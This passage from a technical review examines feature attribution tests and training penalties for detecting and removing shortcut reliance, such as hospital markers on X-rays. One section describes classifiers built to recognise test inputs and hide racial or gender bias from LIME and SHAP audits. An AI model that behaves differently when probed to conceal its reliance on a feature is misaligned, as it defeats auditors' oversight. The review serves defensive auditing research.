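A swap can also suggest dependence where there is none. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* describes a classifier for cows and camels that does not use the sky. Covering the sky with a uniform color may still change the prediction, because the training data contained no such images. A gray patch over a hospital marker could have the same effect. One control is to put an identical patch on an empty part of the film and compare the two effects.

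If there are images where the feature misleads, such as X-rays of healthy patients that carry the marker, researchers can measure the model's accuracy on them without editing anything. But those images may come from a different hospital with different equipment, which could also lower accuracy. Agreement between this test and a swap is more convincing than either result alone.

A tester could also adapt Zimmermann and colleagues' idea by copying the model, adding a dependence of known size on the marker, and checking that the chosen test detects it. The added dependence would be flat at the training values, so the gradient would fail this check.

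### When integrated gradients are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients can be useless for questions about how a model behaves near a given input. This limits their value as a general test, even though they did well on the cubic and resisted most of Wang and colleagues' façades.

Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify. The theorem needs three further conditions:

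- The feature can take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighborhood in question.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any of the ways under consideration inside the neighborhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviors.

Suppose a user wants to distinguish two behaviors, such as "the output ignores this feature near x" and "the output rises with it". The user sees the attribution and applies any decision rule. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the rule by its specificity, the worst-case chance of recognizing the first behavior, and its sensitivity, the worst-case chance of recognizing the second. They prove that

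specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than a coin flip can guarantee.

With one feature s, integrated gradients from 0 to 1 give f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. One model's output might rise by 1 between s = 0 and s = 0.8 and then stay flat. Another's might rise from 0 to 3 at s = 0.8, then fall to 1 with a slope of −10. Both get a score of 1 at s = 1, though only the second responds to small changes there. Adjusting the function away from the input can therefore produce any score, whatever the local behavior.

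This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which way to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. For images, though, each "feature" was a single pixel, and in the main results it moved by up to 10% of its range. An important exception to the theorem is a feature that is either present or absent, with a baseline that differs from the input only in that feature. Completeness then makes the score equal to the effect of a swap.

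They also state that the plain gradient is always correct for small enough changes. This is true of any single model, but their proposition chooses one distance δ for a whole class of models, and no such distance exists for a rich class. Suppose a model's output changes by (2ε/δ)·a² when the feature moves by a. Its gradient at a = 0 is zero, just like a constant model's, but its output changes by 2εδ within the distance δ, which is twice the proposition's threshold for a sensitive model. The gradient is reliable across a class only if the models' curvature is limited.

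Their constructive answer is to query the model repeatedly. To find out whether the output changes by at least ε as one feature moves by up to δ, try n random values and report a dependence if any of them changes the output by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm about a feature that the model ignores. If the slope never exceeds L, the chance of catching a real dependence is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

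With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for 92%. Without the limit on the slope, the response could be a spike too narrow for random values to hit. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. A tester who knows what the marker looks like, and only cares whether it is there, can skip most combinations of pixel values.

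### Models that recognize a test

Querying a model works only if the model treats the altered inputs like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that don't. They took advantage of the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP often use, combining a biased classifier f, a harmless classifier ψ and a detector:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

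The detector was an ordinary random forest trained to tell real records from altered ones. In the experiments, f used only race or gender, and ψ used a foil, an unrelated feature meant to appear in the explanation instead. The data covered criminal defendants (COMPAS), crime rates in US communities, and German loan applicants.

| Data | LIME ranks the foil first | SHAP no longer ranks race or gender first | Agreement with f, version built against SHAP |
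|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built against LIME agreed with f on every held-out record, so they concealed the bias without reducing it. The versions built against SHAP sometimes misclassified real records as altered. On the communities data they disagreed with f a quarter of the time, which removed some of the bias. The attack on LIME also needed a detector with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above about 0.8.

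The same trick could defeat finite differences, or integrated gradients whose path passes through inputs where the marker is only partly present. It is much less likely to defeat tests on real records. These classifiers decided everything by race or gender, so simply comparing their decisions across groups would have exposed them. Where legitimate features also differ between groups, a tester needs realistic swaps. If the swapped record could belong to a real person, the detector has little basis for recognizing it as a test.

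All such tests have limits. Popoola and Sheppard cite a proof that detecting manipulated explanations is NP-hard under certain assumptions, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Explanations can also be misleading when no one has altered the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) considers explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher". Several such explanations are usually true at once, so a lender can choose one that leaves out the sensitive feature.

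### Can an evaluation spot a false explanation?

Researchers also use these tests to grade explanations, and a manipulated model may distort the grades too. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt Slack and colleagues' classifiers in ten versions. For each version, they wrote some explanations that correctly ranked race or gender first and others that ranked a foil first. A good measure should score the correct explanations higher.

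Two of the measures, PGI and PGU, alter features and record how much the model's output changes. PGI alters the features rated important in an explanation, so a larger change indicates a better explanation, while PGU alters those rated unimportant, so a smaller change does. The third measure, the researchers' own AXE, finds the real records most similar to the one in question, comparing only the features rated important. Without altering any features, it checks whether the model's outputs for those records predict its output for the one in question.

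PGU failed in seven of the ten cases, PGI in three and AXE in none. For the German credit model built to fool LIME, PGI gave the correct explanation 0.032 and the false one 0.148, while AXE gave them 1.000 and 0.680. The count understates PGI's failures because it compares the correct explanation only with the foils. In the COMPAS model built to fool LIME with one foil, PGI was counted as successful because it gave race 0.006 and the foil 0, although it gave the remaining features 0.067 on average. If the correct explanation also had to beat the remaining features, PGI would pass only four cases, and AXE would still pass all ten.

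Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, report that AXE detected this kind of manipulation 100% of the time. The figure comes from the same ten cases, so it adds no new evidence. The cases are also easy for AXE because each model's decisions on real data followed a single feature almost perfectly.

AXE would detect the cubic's dependence on s, because real records with s = 1 and s = −1 get different outputs. But it measures whether a feature predicts the output, and a feature can do that without the model using it. AXE resists manipulation because it uses only real data, but this also means that, like projection onto the data surface, it can't tell whether a model relies on a disease or on a marker that always accompanies it.

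### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Someone has to think of a marker before they can swap it. Heatmaps seem to avoid this problem, since they might draw attention to a shortcut that nobody had considered.

Attribution maps can reveal a model's dependence on a shortcut under favorable conditions. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds in front of skies and dogs in front of bamboo. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network predicted the animal paired with that background in 97% of cases, which confirmed the shortcut without any heatmap. All fifteen attribution methods tested put substantial weight on the background. The similarity between each method's maps and a reference map based on its own result for the background alone ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. Even so, when 54 people rated whether a model like this was fit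 for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating was 2 with maps from gradients or SmoothGrad and 3 with maps from integrated gradients.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used a more realistic task in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of images in datasets that included hand X-rays labeled by bone age. They tested whether a network used the shortcut with what amounts to a swap, adding the signal to images that lacked it and counting how often the prediction switched to the associated class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

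On X-rays with the tag, the spurious network's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map showing only the tag. The normal network's maps scored 0.56, even though the swap had ruled out any substantial reliance on the tag. A bright tag on a heatmap was therefore weak evidence that a network used it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

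On X-rays without the tag, the gradient maps of the two networks had a similarity of 0.37. This is weak on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, so the maps did differ, although the paper concludes that they do not reveal an unknown shortcut. A hospital would find this difference hard to use in practice because it has only one network and no normal version to compare it with.

They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network for classifying dog breeds, again on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the median answers for the spurious network:

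| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag" or "stripes". Participants rejected the network only when they used TCAV, and only after someone had told them what kind of shortcut to look for.

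## Training methods that remove the dependence as well as the gradient

Once a hospital has confirmed that its network uses a marker, it needs to train one that does not. Penalizing the marker's gradient can fail, but it sometimes works. The best evidence comes from adversarial defenses, because researchers there penalized gradients and then attacked the networks, which showed whether the output had become less sensitive to input changes.

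### Penalizing the whole input gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers to minimize

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

where L is the cross-entropy. A network could have escaped this penalty by becoming overconfident, but that doesn't seem to have happened. On handwritten digits, the penalized network's probabilities for the wrong classes were small but not zero, while those of a defensively distilled network vanished.

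The penalized networks resisted large image changes computed on other networks better than distilled or adversarially trained networks did, but they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients, which is the opposite of what masking would produce. Adversarial examples computed on a penalized network fooled every other network about equally well. On two of the three datasets, attacks on the distilled networks usually returned the image unchanged because the gradient had rounded to zero.

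So the penalty had not ruined the gradients, and some of the robustness was real. How much is unclear, because the accuracy tests used only one-step attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran iterative attacks, but found accuracy a poor measure for them because many of the altered digits had come to look like the attack's target digit.

### Penalizing curvature

A gradient penalty does not directly control how the loss behaves a short distance from the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) observed in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. They asked whether reducing the curvature directly would make a network robust.

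Suppose the loss at a correctly classified image has to rise by c before the network makes a mistake. Let g be the gradient of the loss and ν its largest curvature in any direction. If a quadratic function describes the loss well near the image, the smallest change that fools the network has a length of at least

(‖g‖ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

As the gradient shrinks to zero, this length approaches √(2c/ν), where ν is the curvature. This is the Taylor bound on hidden dependence, solved for distance. With c = 1, the distance is 1 if ν is 2, but only 0.1 if ν is 200. Shrinking the gradient therefore helps only up to a limit set by the curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

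Their penalty, CURE, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a distance h away:

‖∇L(x + h·z) − ∇L(x)‖²

Here z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. Because the two points are a finite distance apart, the penalty accounts for the kinks of a ReLU network, which an exact second derivative would miss.

After 20 epochs of further training with this penalty, an 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack with changes of up to 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network reached 41.4% with the penalty and 45.8% with adversarial training. When the larger network was trained with the penalty, a 100-step attack lowered its accuracy only slightly further, to 41.1%, and the gradient-free SPSA attack left it at 44.5%. Since the longer attack was barely stronger and the gradient-free attack was weaker, there is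 little reason to suspect masking.

CURE would not necessarily catch a hidden marker, though. If a feature's derivative is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, so z does not move the feature, and CURE would miss the cubic h(s) from the earlier examples. A random direction would move s, but a short step would barely change the cubic's slope. The slope changes by only 0.03 within a distance of 0.01 from s = 1, compared with 1.1 within 0.5.

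### Why the activation function matters

For years, gradient penalties did much worse than adversarial training on large datasets. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) nearly closed the gap on ImageNet with a simple penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient at unaltered images. The paper used a Swin Transformer, an image classifier with smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The middle columns show accuracy under AutoAttack.

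| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

They also ran the standard checks for masking. A 100-step attack using the penalized network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to about 54%, while adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network reduced it only to 63.59%. Doubling the length of most of AutoAttack's component attacks raised their success by only 0.02%, and accuracy fell smoothly toward zero as the permitted change to the input grew. These results are the strongest evidence so far that penalizing gradients only at the training points can change how a network behaves around them.

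The same penalty failed on a ReLU network. A 50-layer ResNet kept 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack with ReLU units and 30.00% with GeLU, a smooth alternative. With adversarial training, the choice hardly mattered (31.60% and 32.64%). The penalized ReLU network's accuracy on unaltered images also collapsed, to 16.94%, so it had not found a way around the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to optimization. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, and the derivative of the penalty doesn't reflect the jump that occurs when a weight update moves a kink past an image. Even with smooth units, an optimizer that doesn't adapt its step sizes or too high a learning rate at the start could ruin training. Some earlier gradient penalties may therefore have disappointed because training failed to minimize them.

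The penalized network still showed a mild version of the flattening that the cubic illustrates. At the unaltered images, the penalized and adversarially trained networks had equally small gradients, with an average norm of 0.31, and almost the same curvature. As the input moved toward an adversarial example, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalized network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the unaltered images.

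One of their failed experiments comes closer to gaming. Robust networks tend to have heatmaps that follow the edges in an image, so the researchers trained a network to produce such heatmaps, using the absolute value of the gradient. The network learned to produce them, but its gradient flipped sign at high frequency, and it was not robust. When they trained the signed gradient of a class score to follow the edges, accuracy under AutoAttack reached 35.02%. In the failed experiment, ordinary training satisfied an attribution objective without producing the property the researchers wanted. However, that objective rewarded a pattern rather than a small gradient on a forbidden feature.

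The choice of what to differentiate can open a loophole too. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, argue that ordinary gradient penalties overlook features specific to classes other than the one penalized. They instead penalize the gradient of

log Σₖ exp S(k)

and report that their networks' heatmaps give less weight to irrelevant parts of an image. But subtracting this quantity from every logit makes it zero everywhere and leaves every probability unchanged. In principle, then, a network could bring this penalty to zero and depend on a forbidden feature as much as before.

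The main results for CURE and the Swin Transformer cover changes of at most 8 and 4 brightness levels per pixel, respectively. Switching a marker from black to white changes each of its pixels by 255 levels, and robustness to the smaller changes doesn't show how the models would respond to that switch.

### Training on altered features

Heo and colleagues drop the gradient and train the network to keep its answer when the marked features change. Let m be 1 for marked features and 0 for the others. Their loss is

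L(x, y) + ρ · max over |δᵢ| ≤ κ of L(x + m·δ, y)

where κ limits how far each marked feature can move and ρ sets the weight of the second term. This is adversarial training restricted to the features that should not matter. Someone now has to choose κ, and so decide which alterations make sense, a step that Ross and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

In the example with a marker s that is always −1 or 1 and always matches the class, a small κ has little effect. At s = 0.9 the cubic's output is still 0.99, so the loss barely rises. Once κ reaches 1, the ranges around the two training values meet at s = 0. A model that relied only on s would have to give two different answers at that point, so it has to use another feature. When κ is below 1, a model can still change its output in the gap between the ranges, as it can under a gradient penalty, but here the trainer controls the width of the gap.

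The maximum is hard to compute, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

- The sampled version adds random noise to the marked features and averages the loss.
- The adversarial version searches for the worst change with projected gradient descent, usually in seven steps. It can miss the worst change, and a network in training could in principle weaken the search.
- The interval version replaces each marked feature with its whole permitted range and calculates, layer by layer, a range certain to contain every unit's output. Training then uses the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logits for the others. Nothing within the limit can be worse than this, so the network cannot hide a bad case from it.

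The size of κ mattered in their tests of the adversarial version on the harder decoy dataset, where the decoy fills half the image. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of test images a network classifies least accurately (here, one of the ten digits), was 51.4% with κ = 3. With κ = 0.1 it was 13.6%, barely above the 10.5% of ordinary training.

Their Theorem 2 is the counterpart to the earlier result on gradient penalties and uses the same Gaussian process, in which a small α/β means a smooth function. When the forbidden feature moves by δ, the theorem limits the change in output:

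|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C · (α/β) · δ_max · f_max

Here δ_max is the largest shift in the forbidden feature, and f_max is the largest output. The new quantity, the coverage C, is the largest distance, over all possible inputs, between an input's forbidden feature and that of the nearest input where training has made the loss small. It is zero if training has covered every possible input. Better coverage therefore reduces the dependence without the smoothing of the whole function that a gradient penalty needs.

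The theorem takes the coverage as given, so it cannot be used to predict how much coverage a particular training run will achieve. The proof also has gaps. Its bound on a weighted sum fails if positive and negative terms cancel, and it treats the output as identical at all covered points, although the loss there is only below a threshold. The formula is therefore not a guarantee, although the argument that coverage can replace smoothness is sensible.

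### When many features are irrelevant

A marker usually covers many pixels, and Heo and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 why that weakens the sampled version. Suppose a linear model predicts a number y from D irrelevant features and one relevant feature. In the training data, each irrelevant feature equals y exactly, and the relevant one equals y plus noise with variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best weights are then 1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature and K/(D + K) for the relevant one.

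| Irrelevant features (K = 10) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the relevant feature | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Combined weight of the irrelevant ones | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The noise on different pixels averages out, so a thousand noisy copies of the answer still give a very accurate estimate of it. The model can therefore still reduce its training loss by using them.

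The proposition doesn't directly apply to the other two versions. In a linear model, the worst change moves all the irrelevant features together and shifts the prediction by κ times the sum of their absolute weights, however many there are. Heo and colleagues expect those two versions to have trouble too, but because the worst change is harder to find or bound when it involves many features.

### Benchmark results

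Heo and colleagues compared the methods on the harder decoy dataset and two sets of real images. The plant images show healthy and diseased leaves. Networks tend to use the background in these images, so the test images had a uniform one. In the ISIC images of skin lesions, about half of the benign lesions have a colored patch beside them, but none of the malignant ones do. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, and training time on the ISIC images relative to ordinary training.

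| Training | Decoy | Plants | Skin lesions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 2.3 |
| Sampled changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | – |
| Adversarial changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 4.9 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | 2.2 |
| Adversarial changes and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 7.0 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 3.5 |

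Sampling did poorly on the decoy data, as Proposition 1 suggests it would. The other two versions clearly beat the gradient penalty on the plants, but on the skin lesions the differences were within the variation between runs. On the decoy data, two methods that each left worst-group accuracy near 50% reached 95% when combined.

The gradients help explain why. With interval bounds, the typical gradient on the decoy was 6.7, about 2,900 times larger than with the gradient penalty, yet the two networks had nearly the same worst-group accuracy. Choosing between them by the size of this gradient would have strongly favored the penalized network for no benefit. Relative to the gradient on the real digit, however, the decoy's gradient was larger in the penalized network (26%) than in the interval-trained one (5%). Interval training had kept the digit dominant without fully suppressing the decoy.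 Combining the two methods kept both the decoy's gradient and its ratio to the digit's gradient low.

In a test close to a swap, Heo and colleagues also painted over the colored patches in the benign skin images with an average color. This lowered accuracy on these images from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks given adversarial training on the patches, from 98.5% to 81.6% for those given interval training, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for those trained with the combined interval method. The results varied by 10 to 17 points between runs, and the painted area may have confused the networks, but the drops suggest that networks trained specifically to ignore the patch still used it to some extent.

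### Penalizing the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, returned to the gradient but extended the penalty beyond the training points. They named their method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons", and its loss is

L(x, y) + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m · ∇ₓf(x + m·ξ)‖

The second term is the largest gradient on the marked features within ε of their current values. In the two-unit ReLU network from earlier, the slope is 2 for s between −0.5 and 0.5 and zero elsewhere. At s = 1, the new penalty is therefore zero for ε = 0.4 and 2 for ε = 0.6. As with κ, the region must be large enough to include points where the slope is nonzero.

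If it does, a small penalty guarantees a small dependence. When the gradient on the marked features never exceeds δ* within the region, moving those features a distance r changes the output by at most δ*·r, by the mean value theorem. Ghitu and colleagues state a weaker limit, δ*·ε·(1 + ε/2). Their proof assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the curvature. This is false. For example, the slope of 0.001 · sin(1000s) never exceeds 1, but its curvature reaches 1,000. Their limit still holds because the mean value theorem already implies it. However, they expected R4 to beat the methods of Heo and colleagues partly because those methods leave the curvature term uncontrolled, and the mistake undermines that reason.

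R4 also has sampled, adversarial and certified forms. The sampled form tries random changes and keeps the one that alters the gradient most. The adversarial form uses gradient ascent to search for the point where the gradient differs most from its value at x. The certified form computes a range for each derivative by passing ranges forward through the network and then backward through the gradient calculation.

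The formulas for all three forms measure how much the gradient changes within the region, whereas the loss above refers to the gradient's size. As written, they would miss a linear dependence such as z = 10s, whose gradient never changes, unless training also penalized the gradient at x itself. The adversarial form has a further weakness in ReLU networks, which Ghitu and colleagues used for most of their experiments. Its search follows second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in these networks. Attacks on heatmaps had to get around the same form of gradient masking.

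The certified form has no such problem, but its ranges can be too wide. If s varies from −1 to 3 in the two-unit network, each unit can be on or off, so the calculation allows slopes from −2 to 2. But the true slope is always 0 or 2, because the second unit is never on without the first. Each additional layer can compound this error.

### What R4 achieved

Ghitu and colleagues used the original, easier Decoy MNIST, which has a small square in the corner, so their Decoy MNIST figures can't be compared with those of Heo and colleagues. Decoy DERM applies the same idea to skin images. The table again shows worst-group accuracy.

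| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Ross penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Ross penalty on SmoothGrad | 85.3% | 70.8% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
| Interval bounds and Ross penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Sampled R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adversarial R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
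| Certified R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

On Decoy MNIST, the Ross penalty produced most of the improvement, and certified R4 removed well over half of the remaining errors in the worst group. On the real skin lesions, certified R4 was no better than the older interval method, given a standard deviation of 9 points. Applying the Ross penalty to SmoothGrad, a less erratic explanation, made little difference anywhere.

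Decoy IMDB is a test of the idea on text. In the training data, every positive film review began with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", and the test reviews contained one of the two at random. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with ordinary training, 64.7% with the Ross penalty and 83.0% with adversarial R4. For text, adversarial R4 replaces each misleading word with whichever other listed word produces the largest gradient. It therefore uses inputs that could occur, much as a swap does, but it penalizes the gradient at those inputs, not the change in output. These results also varied widely between runs.

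Ghitu and colleagues attribute the gains to a drop in gradient fragility. Gradient fragility is the average width of the certified range of the gradient on a set of features when those features change by up to ε.

| Training | DERM, marked | DERM, relevant | Lesions, marked | Lesions, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6,742 | 7,919 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Ross penalty | 5,763 | 5,812 | 0.0017 | 0.002 |
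| Certified R4 | 1.3 | 454 | 0.90 | 1.07 |

On Decoy DERM, the Ross penalty lowered the fragility of the marked features by only 15%, while certified R4 lowered it to almost nothing. This is limited evidence that the Ross penalty flattens the gradient at the training points and leaves it free to vary elsewhere, because fragility is a bound rather than a measurement. Certified R4 trains on that bound, so its fragility will be low, while a high value for another network may only mean that the calculation was loose. The Ross penalty also raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points, so it had removed a large part of the dependence on the marked features.

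The results on real skin lesions show the opposite danger. The Ross penalty reduced fragility to almost zero for both the marked and the relevant features, and it had the best ratio between the two of any method. But its average accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 82.0% for ordinary training, because the network had become insensitive to the lesions as well as to the patches. Certified R4 had twice the fragility of ordinary training on the patches, yet its worst-group accuracy was 20 points higher. Across these datasets, fragility is about as unreliable a guide to dependence as the gradient.

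### What these methods cost

The methods that target a particular shortcut, from the Ross penalty to R4, need someone to annotate the irrelevant features. On the two decoy datasets, certified R4 lost less than 10 points of worst-group accuracy when Ghitu and colleagues reduced the training data and the annotations together, and they report that annotating 20% of the examples can be enough. The accuracy of the annotations matters more than their number. Annotations that are too large do the most damage because they also suppress relevant features, while those that are slightly too small do little harm. Ross preferred a penalty to deleting features because even annotations made by people may be imprecise. With perfect annotations, a hospital could blank out the marker in every image.

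Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of annotated examples while leaving weight decay at its usual setting, and the worst-group accuracy of every method that used weight decay hardly changed. It did change when they varied the weight decay. They suspect that in much of the earlier work, weight decay did the most to suppress the shortcut, or was at least indispensable. That fits the argument that a gradient penalty works only on smooth functions, and it makes past successes of attribution regularization harder to interpret. Certified R4 needed no weight decay on Decoy MNIST and failed only when it had no annotations.

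Computing the intervals takes up to four times as long as an ordinary forward and backward pass, which is practical. Network size is the greater obstacle, and Heo and colleagues recommend interval training only for networks with fewer than about four layers. The accuracy of certified R4 fell quickly when Ghitu and colleagues used a different number of layers from the one they had tuned it for, although its fragility stayed near zero. They report no certified results for their two larger models, ResNet-18 and the language model BERT. They used the sampled and adversarial forms on those models, and these forms can miss the worst case.

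A penalty on marked features does not cover a shortcut that nobody has marked, and it may make the model rely on that shortcut more. Ghitu and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which networks trained to avoid one shortcut relied more heavily on another. They regard this as a problem with finding shortcuts, not with their method, but a hospital would have to find the shortcuts as well as train the model not to use them.

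R4 improves on the earlier methods mainly for small networks with well-marked shortcuts. Mehrpanah and colleagues found in 2026 that a high learning rate makes heatmaps more stable without any penalty, but this is not evidence of a similar improvement in larger networks, because their experiments measured the stability of explanations and not whether a network had stopped using a particular feature.
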